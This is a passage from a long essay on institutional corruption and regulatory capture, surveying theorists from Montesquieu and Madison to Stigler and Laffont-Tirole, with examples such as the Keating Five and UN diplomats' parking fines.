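Mark Warren, another theorist whom Thompson reviews, holds that everyone a collective decision might affect should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake. He defines corruption as duplicitous exclusion, in which officials profess this rule but break it, benefiting insiders at other people's expense. In Lincoln, taxpayers had $2 billion at stake, but nobody arranged for them to meet the examiners. Warren's account makes clear who suffers, which Thompson's tests do not. But it requires hypocrisy, and Thompson objects that many politicians who raise money do so openly and mean well.

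Seumas Miller places more responsibility on individuals and uses the word "corruption" only when someone is at fault. On his definition, an official corrupts an institution by undermining its purpose or processes, or the character of someone who works in it, if he intended or foresaw the effect or could have avoided contributing to it. Miller would therefore call even honest politicians corrupt if together they could reform a bad system of campaign finance but don't. Thompson thinks this hides what makes the problem so hard to solve, which is that no senator can change the system alone and each has good reason to keep raising money in the meantime.

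In practice Miller and Lessig are closer than their definitions suggest. Lessig says a member of Congress does no wrong by raising campaign money but does wrong by failing to work for a different system. Miller would also ask her to work for one. They disagree about whether to call her corrupt until she succeeds. The choice of definition matters more to an ethics committee, which on Miller's view must establish what each official knew or could have done. On Thompson's view the committee can enforce rules against conflicts of interest without determining anyone's state of mind, because such rules require officials to avoid situations that have led to corruption before.

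### Two meanings of dependence

Republican theory also uses the word "dependence" in another sense. Philip Pettit, a contemporary republican philosopher, defines freedom as non-domination. *Classifying Corruption* (Dawood, 2014) summarises his view that one person dominates another if he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when only the powerful person's will governs it and he can ignore the interests of those it affects. Having this power is enough, so a kind master who never gives an order still dominates his slave. A state avoids dominating its citizens only if something, such as the rule of law or the separation of powers, forces it to follow the common good.

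Sparling argues that republicans have used "dependence" for two different conditions. Dominating dependence is that of a courtier who must submit or be executed. Corrupting dependence is material reliance, as when someone's living comes from another person. Sparling traces the worry about material reliance through the republican tradition, from Machiavelli and Harrington to Bolingbroke and the American founders, and places Lessig in the same line. He thinks Pettit has neglected this worry because Pettit uses a stricter definition.

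Many of Walpole's office-holders were rich men with seats of their own, and he could not imprison them or take their land, so Pettit's definition gives little reason to call them unfree. They were still poor overseers, because they depended on him for offices they wanted to keep. Dependence and domination can also occur together but affect different people. Keating did not dominate the senators, who could have refused to see him. But savers and taxpayers were subject to the power of officials who had a reason to put Keating's interests first, which is close to what Pettit means by domination.

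The remedies also differ. Secure tenure and a right of appeal protect an official from threats, but they do little to reduce the influence of a second income she wants to keep.

Sparling warns of something reformers tend to miss, which is that if people who rely on others for a living make bad citizens, a republic can respond either by spreading property more widely or by excluding the poor from public life. Harrington used the argument for both purposes. Aristotle's story of the penniless Spartan ephors can be used to support the same two conclusions. Lessig avoids the problem by criticizing Congress's reliance on donors and leaving the ordinary citizen's vote alone.

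### Is dependence really corruption?

The election-law scholar Richard Hasen suspects that Lessig has given a new name to inequality. The dispute has legal consequences in the United States. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed limits on corporate election spending because of its "corrosive and distorting effects". In *Citizens United* (2010) the Court rejected that reasoning as an argument about equality, and it now accepts limits only to prevent explicit exchanges. According to Dawood, Hasen argues that dependence corruption is the same distortion of policy by money. Lessig replies that the distortion results from the dependence, and that improper dependence could exist in a much more equal society.

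Walpole's Parliament supports Lessig here, because the king's minister would still have had posts to give away even if every subject of George II had been equally rich. Hasen's objection is stronger against Lessig's own test. The business association fails that test because most citizens can't afford to join it, and this argument depends mostly on unequal wealth.

Dawood raises a different doubt, that improper dependence leads to corruption without being corruption itself. She reads the framers as using "corruption" to mean the use of public power for private ends, by institutions as well as individuals. They protected the president's salary from Congress, for instance, so that he would not become dependent on Congress and then be corrupted by it. On her view, a critic who shows that legislators rely on donors has shown a danger, but must still show that they misused their power. Dawood's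 usage is closer to ordinary speech, but the distinction matters less than it seems to for designing an overseer, because dependence can be reason enough to act before any misuse occurs, as when a court removes a judge from his brother's trial before he rules.

Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti locate the fault in officials. They argue that an official is corrupt when she uses the power of her office to pursue an agenda that she could not publicly justify by the office's mandate. This definition would cover a senator who pressured examiners purely to keep a donor happy, but not one who sincerely believed that the examiners were being unfair to Keating because he had heard Keating's side at length and nobody else's. Thompson's tests cover both senators, and he can still hold that each had a responsibility to try to change the conditions they worked under.

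The most troublesome objection is that people disagree about an institution's purpose. Lessig defines institutional corruption as influence that weakens an institution or diverts it from its purpose, and he says the definition is neutral enough to apply to the Mafia. For Congress, he takes the purpose from the Constitution. But Madison's phrase was about voting rules, and Dawood doubts that the framers expected representatives to respond to all citizens on matters of policy. Lessig also claims that an observer can recognise dependence corruption without studying the procedures an institution needs, but the observer must still know whom the institution was meant to depend on, and people disagree about that too. A bank regulator might owe its loyalty to depositors, taxpayers or the elected politicians who wrote its statute, and the five senators could have claimed to speak for those politicians.

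Thompson's solution is to put procedure before purpose. He argues that governments have many purposes and change them, so citizens need a fair process for choosing among them. In his view, influence that subverts this process is corrupt whatever the purpose. People who disagree about how strictly to regulate lenders can still agree that a lender's owner should not get a private hearing through senators he helped to fund. They have less common ground when the owner's money has also influenced the rules about who gets a hearing.

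## The constitutional view: divided power can do without virtue

Fair procedures need people to defend them, and those best placed to do so are often the officials whose conduct is in doubt. Constitutional writers proposed using the rivalry between these officials to protect the procedures. Machiavelli thought good laws fail among corrupt citizens, but these writers hoped that well-arranged offices could work even among selfish ones.

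### Montesquieu on England and Venice

The French jurist Montesquieu gave the idea its best-known European form in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He writes that everyone who has power is apt to abuse it and to push his authority as far as it will go, so even virtue needs limits. He thought those limits had to come from somebody else's power, and therefore wanted different people to make the laws, carry them out and judge cases. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical ones for his own use.

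Montesquieu took England as his model and studied what each part of its government could refuse. The king can't draft a bill but can reject one, since otherwise the legislature would soon strip him of his powers. The nobles can reject a tax but not amend it, because somebody could gain a great deal by corrupting them on taxation. The legislature can't halt the executive's work, but it can examine how ministers have carried out its laws. When a minister breaks the law, the people's representatives accuse him before the nobles. Montesquieu reasons that an ordinary court might give way to so powerful an accuser, while the nobles don't share the accuser's interests and passions.

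Venice also had separate bodies for making laws, executing them and judging cases. Montesquieu accepts that they sometimes moderated one another, but he calls them "almost one and the same power" because they all drew their members from the same nobility. So on his view, separate offices do little good unless the people in them want different things.

Montesquieu predicts that England will lose its liberty when its legislature becomes more corrupt than its executive. Walpole's critics had warned of something similar for much of his ministry, which ended only six years before The Spirit of the Laws appeared.

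### Madison on ambition and faction

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison asks how to keep each branch of the proposed American government within its own powers, since written limits alone had proved inadequate. He proposes giving the people in each branch both the legal means, such as a veto, and the personal motives to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes. The motive comes from tying an official's own interest to the rights of the office, so that a senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work becomes less important himself.

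Dividing power works only if each branch has a will of its own, so Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. A strict version of this rule would require the people to choose legislators, executives and judges "through channels, having no communication whatever with one another". He relaxed it for judges, partly because the work needs special qualifications and partly because a judge who serves for life soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him. He was less flexible about pay, because he thought that if the legislature could control a judge's salary, the judge's independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

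*The Federalist 10* (1787) deals with citizens instead of officials. Madison defines a faction as a group that shares some passion or interest opposed to other citizens' rights or to the common good. He thinks the most common cause is the unequal distribution of property. Removing the causes would mean abolishing liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests. Nor can the republic count on leaders to reconcile the groups, since "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." Madison relies instead on the size of the republic, because a large one contains so many interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. If one does, its members will have trouble finding one another and acting together, especially since people with dishonest purposes trust each other less as their number grows.

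Madison says much less about small factions. A minority may obstruct the government, but he expects the majority to defeat it "by regular vote". That is reassuring about schemes that require a vote, but Keating needed only a meeting between five senators and some bank examiners, which the public never voted on. Madison's point about distrust also implies that a few rich men can coordinate more easily than a crowd. His argument is therefore a better defence against a hostile majority than against a wealthy few.

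Madison did not think structure alone was enough. He called dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and structural safeguards "auxiliary precautions", and he hoped that large electorates would choose better representatives.

Another reason to prefer structure is that good rulers die. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, gives the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who supported religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no institution that bound his successors to his values. The essay contrasts his rule with England's settlement after the revolution of 1688, as the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe it. Before the revolution, the Crown had often broken the terms of its loans. Afterwards it needed Parliament's consent to change them. Parliament committed itself to funding the state and could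 credibly threaten to remove a king. Both sides gained by keeping the bargain, so it did not depend on either being honest. But the settlement protected Parliament's independence less well than it protected the Crown's lenders, since it let Walpole fill Parliament with office-holders.

### The Anti-Federalist reply

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the American Constitution, doubted that its branches would oppose one another. A Pennsylvanian who signed himself Centinel made the case in October 1787, before either of Madison's essays appeared. He was answering John Adams, who wanted three balanced powers in every government. Centinel argued that this requires three groups of equal weight, with interests so distinct that no two will ever combine against the third. He thought nobody had found a real example. He also thought that even if someone built one, people differ so much in talent and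 industry that one group would soon pull ahead, and each gain in power would help it win the next.

Centinel also thought a complicated government makes it harder to know whom to blame. When something goes wrong, some citizens will accuse the senate and others the house, and the guilty may keep their seats. He preferred Pennsylvania's system, with a single legislative chamber, short terms and compulsory rotation out of office, so that voters with a grievance "cannot mistake the authors." But he believed that a free government could exist only where the people were virtuous and property was fairly equal, so his alternative needed the civic virtue that Madison was trying to do without.

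Another pseudonymous critic, the Federal Farmer, argued in January 1788 that both houses of Congress would contain "the same kind of men", with similar interests, connections and social rank. They would follow the same policies, and the partitions between the two branches would be "merely those of the building in which they sit". This is Montesquieu's complaint about Venice, applied to a country without a hereditary nobility. The Federal Farmer proposed a larger House, with elections designed to draw most of its members from the body of the people.

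The Federal Farmer still approved of two chambers. He observed that two assemblies tend to compete even when the same kind of men fill them, and that a second reading of every law encourages caution. He thereby conceded part of Madison's case. Two rich men in rival offices may fight hard over whose office decides, which helps if the danger is a president who wants the Senate's powers. They have less reason to fight over a law that benefits rich men generally. Separate offices should therefore do more to stop one official from seizing power than to stop a class from serving its own interests.

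### Parties that join the branches

The branches more commonly unite through a shared party, according to the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, they argue that the framers failed to foresee how party politics could overwhelm the constitutional structure. Members of Congress who share the president's party usually gain when he succeeds and lose when he is disgraced, which gives them a reason not to investigate him. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, an account of the article, notes that one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

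Levinson and Pildes don't expect the courts to compensate for weak oversight by Congress. Judges generally uphold what a president does when Congress has authorised it or silently accepted it, and a Congress run by his own party often does one or the other. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court found that Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force was enough to justify military detentions. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strong judicial review may be possible "only when least necessary". One of their remedies is to give the minority party, which has a motive to investigate, oversight tools of its own, such as the power to issue subpoenas.

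Famous investigations fit their argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place when a Republican was president and Democrats controlled Congress. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because a list of successes leaves out the abuses that divided governments ignored. An opposition party can also open an investigation that the facts don't justify.

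Parties are not always united, either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by NYU Law, called the article very good but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He cited Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president, though without notable success. Gregory Elinson develops the point by examining the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and major reform attempts in areas such as health care. He argues that disagreement inside a party is central to how far a president threatens Congress's authority, so party control of each branch is not enough to explain that threat.

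*Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers*, by Stephen Gardbaum, argues that parties and voting systems can join powers that a constitution separates, but can also separate powers that it joins. A parliamentary government that depends on several parties, for instance, may face more resistance from its own coalition than an American president faces from a friendly Congress.

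### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose a company can escape a safety rule only by capturing a regulator, an auditor and a court. If it has a 20 percent chance with each, and capturing one doesn't make capturing the others more likely, its chance of capturing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125. But overseers can share a party, a class or a funder, and capturing one can then make capturing the others more likely.

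Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the company wins over someone who funds all three overseers, and that this alone is enough to capture them. In the other 90 percent of cases, the odds are as before. The company's chance of capturing all three is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 0.107, which is more than 13 times as high. This is partly because the funder makes each overseer easier to capture. But even if each overseer's total risk stays at 20 percent, with half of it coming from the funder, the chance of capturing all three is still about 0.101.

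A fourth overseer with the same funder would reduce the company's chance only from 0.107 to 0.101, and adding more could never bring it below 0.1. Staff honest enough to halve the company's separate chance with each of the original three overseers would also lower the total only to about 0.101, but halving the risk from the funder would reduce it to about 0.058.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of a shared cause so precisely. In real institutions, a shared cause is often hard to notice. Three favourable reports might come from independent overseers who found nothing wrong, or from overseers who all rely on the same compromised source. The calculation helps explain why Madison cared so much about separate channels of appointment, and why it mattered that the Venetian tribunals all came from one nobility. But it assumes that a single honest overseer can stop the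 company.

### Acton's dictum and the evidence on character

Montesquieu's remark about power and abuse is less famous than one the English historian Lord Acton made in 1887. Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy whom he thought too lenient towards popes, that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He added that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence and not authority, so he also had informal power in mind.

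The dictum could be true because power changes people, because dishonest people are keener to get power, or because powerful people face fewer penalties for doing what others would do if they could. A state needs better selection if the trouble is who seeks power, but the constitutional writers are right to concentrate on enforcement if the trouble is the lack of penalties.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tested whether people who cheat are more likely to want government jobs. They had students in India roll dice in private and report the results, and paid more for higher scores. They could not tell whether a particular student lied, but they could compare the reports with what fair dice would produce. According to The College Fix's *Students who cheat more likely to want government jobs, study finds*, more than a third of the students had scores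 in the top 1 percent of the predicted range, and apparent cheats were 6.3 percent more likely to want government work. The task also predicted corrupt behaviour among working civil servants. Hanna and Wang found that choosing the ablest applicants would not make recruits more honest.

The difference in job preferences is small, though, and wanting a government job is not at all the same as holding great power. The pattern also varies by country. In Denmark, honest students are more likely than dishonest ones to want public service. Perhaps Indian students expected more chances to profit from office, in which case weak enforcement would explain some of the selection too.

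In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) tested whether power itself changes conduct. They made some participants leaders in a game for real money and let them decide what they and their followers received. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that reduced the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much freedom the leader had to choose. Leaders with more followers or more freedom made more selfish choices. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not stop them from acting selfishly as the game went on.

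Because the researchers assigned the power, a desire for it can't explain the result, which makes this the most direct support for Acton. But a leader with more options also has more ways to be selfish, so some of the effect may come from opportunity rather than a change in character. A leader in a short game also has no career to lose or voters to face.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied a real-world privilege, the diplomatic immunity that let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel compared diplomats from 149 countries, who worked in the same part of the city and faced the same lack of punishment. Kuwait's nine diplomats averaged 249 unpaid violations each per year and Egypt's 24 averaged 141, while the Scandinavians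 and Canadians had none.

Character, or at least upbringing, clearly mattered. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption generally left more parking tickets unpaid, and this held after Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income and region. But the pattern was loose, since Kuwait had the worst record although surveys rated it much less corrupt than most of the other countries with bad records.

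Diplomats also committed more violations the longer they stayed, and the increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries. This resembles Acton's account of good people getting worse while nobody can punish them. It might also mean newcomers needed time to learn that the tickets had no consequences.

In autumn 2002 the city gained the power to take diplomatic plates off cars with several unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98 percent almost immediately. Kuwait's average dropped to 0.15 a year and Egypt's to 0.33. Fisman and Miguel conclude that enforcement had a larger effect than differences in national norms, as Madison would have hoped.

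Parking rules are easy to enforce because an officer can see the car and needs no expert to interpret the evidence. The city had known for years which cars were responsible, but it could not take away their plates until the State Department agreed. Neither the city nor the State Department relied on the missions for money or jobs. The penalties might have been much less effective if the diplomats had been paying the traffic officers' wages.

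## The capture view: high stakes win over regulators

Economists who study regulatory capture, in which regulation drifts towards the interests of the regulated industry, begin with what each side stands to gain or lose. A drug approval or an electricity tariff can be worth millions to the company concerned, whereas a New York traffic officer had little to gain from letting a diplomat's car go. Like Madison, these economists assume that people mostly look after themselves. But Madison expected the majority to outvote a selfish minority, while they think small groups usually have the advantage.

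### Why a few firms organise and many citizens don't

The American economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs 50 million people $2 a year each and gives five firms $20 million a year each. A citizen's evening is worth more than the $2 she might save by writing to her representative, and she saves the money anyway if other people get the rule repealed. Nearly everyone therefore leaves the work to someone else, which economists call free riding. Each firm could spend $1 million a year defending the rule and still make a large profit from it, even if the other four did nothing. The firms are also few enough to phone one another and notice who isn't contributing.

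Large groups do sometimes organise. One of Olson's explanations was that a lobbying organisation can attract members by selling them useful services, such as cheap insurance, and use the proceeds to lobby. Without an incentive like this to join, the people who lose a little from each decision tend to be absent when officials make it. Madison expected an oppressive majority to have trouble combining, and these people have the same trouble combining against a small faction.

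### Stigler on what industries want from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a theory of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that the industry benefits from how it is designed and run. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, but readers have associated him with the idea ever since.

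Stigler lists four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products (as butter producers wanted for margarine), and fixed prices. He thinks an industry with enough political power will usually prefer barriers to cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A direct payment of $2.5 billion would have satisfied the industry just as well, but refiners would have had to share it with every new firm that entered the business to collect it. Airlines had such a barrier in the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was set up in 1938 and had not allowed a single new trunk airline by the time Stigler wrote.

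In return for these benefits, the industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. If a politician turns down ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more agreeable. The people who would have lost from the policies these industries wanted rarely give the politician enough support to offset this, because few voters choose a candidate based on oil quotas or airport subsidies.

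Stigler's best evidence comes from the weight limits that every American state placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railways had reason to want low limits, since trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Stigler found that limits were stricter where railways carried freight over shorter distances, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A state protecting its highways would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the pattern supports a mixture of motives.

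Stigler's test on occupational licensing gave his theory weaker support. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large, and so had more votes, or if it was concentrated in cities, where its members could organise a campaign more cheaply. Across eleven occupations, from barbers to vets, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

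This is thin support for a claim about regulation in general. ProMarket's fiftieth-anniversary assessment puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and quotes the sentence about acquired regulation as the main example. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and he knew that firms don't get everything they want. Small oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market.

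### Rival groups

In the 1970s, economists including Sam Peltzman (1976) broadened the theory, picturing officials as arbitrating between competing interests and sometimes deciding against business. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, attribute this change to stronger consumer groups and the decade's experience of regulation. In Peltzman's model, an official who lets an industry raise its price wins the industry's support but loses some of its customers' votes, so he usually keeps the price below what a monopolist would choose.

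Gary Becker added in the 1980s that favours become more wasteful as they grow. A higher price transfers money from buyers to sellers, but it also makes some buyers go without, which benefits nobody. Each extra dollar for the industry therefore costs other people more than a dollar, and the gap widens as the price rises. This gives the losers more reason to resist, if they can organise.

Peltzman later accepted that a rule can serve the public and favour established firms at the same time. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of American drug approval. Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can bear the expense more easily than a small innovator. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Someone who looks only at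 who gained from these rules could mistake a side effect for their purpose.

Stigler's theory has led some writers to want less regulation. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology companies are likely to shape any rules meant to restrain them, and that legislatures should rely mainly on general law, such as fraud and negligence law. But an industry can also benefit from having no rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of capture that covers both lobbying to weaken a rule and lobbying for one that keeps competitors out.

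### What it costs to keep an overseer honest

Olson and Stigler explain why a firm will try to influence its regulator, but they say less about when the regulator will give in. Jean Tirole worked out a basic model of this in 1986, and Laffont and Tirole applied it to regulation in a paper they wrote in 1988 and published in 1991.

The model has three parties: a firm, an agency that oversees it, and Congress, which oversees the agency. The firm is a monopoly, such as an electricity company, and it knows whether its costs are naturally low or high, but Congress doesn't. If Congress pays enough to keep a high-cost firm in business, a low-cost firm can claim to have high costs and keep the difference. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs. It can hide the proof but can't forge it. A low-cost firm therefore gains if the agency finds proof but tells Congress it found nothing.

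Call that gain V. The firm will spend at most V to keep the proof hidden, but what it spends is worth less to the official. A bribe could land them both in court, she would rather have the cash than an expensive dinner, and the job she hopes for may never materialise. In the model, the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give her something she values at one dollar, where λ measures the loss along the way. Each dollar it spends is thus worth k = 1/(1 + λ) to her, and the best offer it can make is worth kV. She has no reason to hide the proof if

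R + qF ≥ kV.

Here R is the extra pay she gets for handing over proof instead of reporting that she found nothing, q is the chance that someone catches her hiding it, and F is what she would then lose. Laffont and Tirole use only the reward R and include the risk of punishment in λ. Writing the expected penalty qF separately makes it easier to see what a government can change.

If k is 0.01, the firm has to spend $100 to give the official a dollar's worth of benefit. Even then, if hiding proof is worth $10 million to the firm, it is worth $100,000 to her, so the reward and expected penalty must together reach at least $100,000. If hiding it is worth $1 billion to the firm, they must total at least $10 million.

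Few governments would pay an inspector $10 million for an honest report. Penalties can't easily make up the difference, because she can lose only what she has. If concealment comes to light one time in five and costs her a career and pension worth $2 million, the expected penalty is $400,000. That is enough to deter her from hiding secrets worth up to $40 million to the firm, but far too little for a secret worth $1 billion.

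This makes precise the claim that concentration strains oversight. A hundred firms with $10 million secrets, each with its own inspector, have as much at stake in total as one firm with a billion-dollar secret. But an ordinary career can outweigh the temptation each of those inspectors faces, and not the temptation facing the single firm's inspector. If the hundred firms shared one secret, each would also prefer that another firm pay to keep it. This is Olson's free-rider problem, which here benefits the public. The effect depends on k as well as V. A law that made influence ten times less efficient would reduce a $10 million temptation to $1 million.

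Treating k as constant is a simplification. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (1998) derive the cost of collusion instead of assuming it, and find that it depends on the size of the stake, how accurate the supervision is, and how much the overseer dislikes risk. A secret worth a hundred times as much may therefore need a reward that is either more or less than a hundred times as large.

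### Making the secret less valuable

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce V, the value of the firm's secret. When the agency reports that it found nothing, Congress can pay the firm on terms closer to repayment of its costs. A low-cost firm then gains less by pretending to have high costs. But a firm that gets most of its costs back has little reason to cut them, and customers pay higher prices.

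In the model, the threat of capture harms the public even if no official takes a bribe, and under Congress's best set of contracts, none does. Tirole compares collusion to the tip of an iceberg whose larger, hidden part is the rules that organisations adopt to prevent it. A country with no bribery cases may have honest officials, or it may be accepting clumsy regulation because it can't trust them.

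Congress could also refuse to let a high-cost firm operate, so that no firm gains by claiming high costs. That works only if the country can do without the firm, so the town with one foundry could not credibly make this threat.

The model also suggests that rival groups may not cancel each other out. Laffont and Tirole add a group of environmentalists who live near a polluting plant and want it to produce less. Congress orders less output from a high-cost firm when it lacks proof of the firm's costs. The environmentalists therefore want the agency to hide proof that costs are high, while a low-cost firm wants it to hide proof that costs are low. To guard against both, Congress has to distort its rules further, and better-organised environmentalists can leave the firm with larger profits. The result changes if the firm's job is to install pollution controls, because proof of its costs then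 leads Congress to order more controls, which the environmentalists want.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that a group's power over an agency depends on what it wants as well as on its money. In their model, an official's freedom lies in being able to hide information from Congress, so groups that benefit when Congress is uninformed have a reason to pay her. Ordinary customers want Congress to know the truth, so they gain nothing by paying her to hide it.

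### What the model leaves out

In the model, professional pride only lowers k, because an official who dislikes serving a private interest needs a larger favour. A large enough V always overcomes her reluctance. But some people would refuse any sum, and an agency staffed with them would be safer than the formula implies. They are difficult to identify in advance, since most officials never receive a million-dollar offer.

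A secret worth a billion dollars usually leaves traces in laboratories, emails and the memories of former employees, so q may rise along with V. A journalist who publishes the evidence also makes the official's silence worthless to the firm. *Regulatory Institutions*, a companion paper by Laffont and Tirole (1988), includes public hearings, where watchdog groups can try to change a rule proposed by a regulator who sides with the industry.

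If ten overseers hold the same proof and any one of them can reveal it, the firm has to win over all ten. Each then needs only a tenth of the reward a single overseer would need, or $1 million in the billion-dollar case. That advantage disappears if they all report to one superior whom the firm can win over instead.

Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that Congress wants only the public good, which Laffont and Tirole call "clearly an oversimplification". The people above a regulator may themselves ask for leniency, as in the Keating Five case. The model also fixes the agency's chance of finding proof, whereas a real inspector can choose not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes payment to stop monitoring. Because she gathers no evidence after that, an investigator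 who searches her files will find nothing she has hidden.

### Influence without payment

In all these versions, an official would report honestly if honesty paid better. But a firm can also influence what she knows and how she understands it, and a bonus for reporting evidence doesn't help if she can't recognise the evidence.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one form of this information capture. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and have to consider them before finalizing the rule. A company with a large technical staff can send thousands of pages. Even if everything in those pages is true, the agency's few specialists then spend months answering them, and groups without their own engineers may give up following the argument. A regulator can also become dependent on a company because it receives too little information, as the foundry inspector did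 when she had only the company's meter readings. In aviation, regulators rely on manufacturers so heavily that they let company employees certify parts of the company's aircraft.

The evidence on comments is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on American rulemaking and reports that early studies found little sign of disproportionate business influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had more effect on final rules. But in a study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may answer a comment mainly to protect the rule in court, but that would still take up staff time, which is part of Wagner's worry. In their own data on AI rules, Tran and colleagues found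 little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture.

James Kwak, another legal scholar, describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's assumptions. This can happen when they see people in the industry as like themselves, know them socially, or look up to them. Kwak developed the idea with financial regulation in mind. A bank examiner who studied with bankers and admires their skill might, without intending any favour, accept their view that a product is safe but demand much stronger proof from a consumer advocate who says it isn't.

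Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from honest persuasion because bankers' arguments are sometimes correct. One sign of capture would be that officials accept an argument from industry after rejecting the same argument, with the same evidence, from someone of lower standing, but real disputes rarely allow such a clear comparison.

The revolving door, the movement of people between regulators and the firms they oversee, can work as an inducement or as a source of knowledge. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer who controls contractors too firmly may damage his chance of a second career with them. Seeing which colleagues get hired is enough to influence him, even if no company makes him an offer. In the model, the prospect of a job counts as a payment with a low k, because the job is uncertain and distant.

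A former industry engineer may also be the only person in an agency who knows where to look for a plant's hidden problems. A ban on moving between industry and the agency would keep such people out, and it would discourage others from joining if it closed off their later careers. The prospect of an industry job can even make an official stricter, because a company that expects hard inspections may want to hire someone who has conducted them. Researchers can't tell from theory which effect is stronger, so they have tried to find out from officials' records.

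Stigler would have rejected lectures on ethics as a remedy. Many economists of his time denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways it regulated, which he thought made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. The way to get a different commission, he wrote, was to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than their services to the carriers. This fits his theory, but it leaves open who would make the change, since he describes the politicians who could do so as selling regulation.

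### How to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), say that anyone who accuses a regulator of capture should set out a defensible account of the public interest in the case, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. People often make the accusation simply because they dislike the regulator's decisions. According to Tran and colleagues, Carpenter urges caution because a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group hasn't captured the regulator.

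One of Stigler's truck rules shows how hard the standard is to meet. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The public wanted cheap freight and undamaged roads. A truck does no extra harm to a road by stopping at a second station, so the rule seems to have shifted from the public interest towards the railways'. Stigler treats this as incontrovertible proof that the railways took part in making the rule. Carpenter and Moss would want letters, testimony or payments that show what the railways did. Without such evidence, it remains possible that legislators acted on their own to keep trains running to small towns, which would be a public purpose even if the rule was a poor way to pursue it.

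Capture requires intent, unlike Thompson's institutional corruption, which needs no bad motive. This requirement protects regulators from careless accusations, but it also makes cultural capture hard to prove. An examiner may have admired bankers since university, without any of them having set out to win her admiration.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has weakened a rule that still does more good than harm. Stigler's critics and admirers can agree that the station rule hurt shippers, but Texas could have repealed it and kept a single weight limit to protect its roads.

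## The oligarchy view: wealth rewrites the rules that limit it

Texas could repeal its station rule only if its legislators had become less influenced by the railways than they were when they passed it. Capture theory usually deals with one agency and one industry at a time, so it leaves open the possibility that a higher body could still correct the agency. Writers on oligarchy doubt that such a body exists. They think great wealth also influences legislatures, courts and constitutions, so replacing a few regulators changes little.

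### Wealth that pays for its own defence

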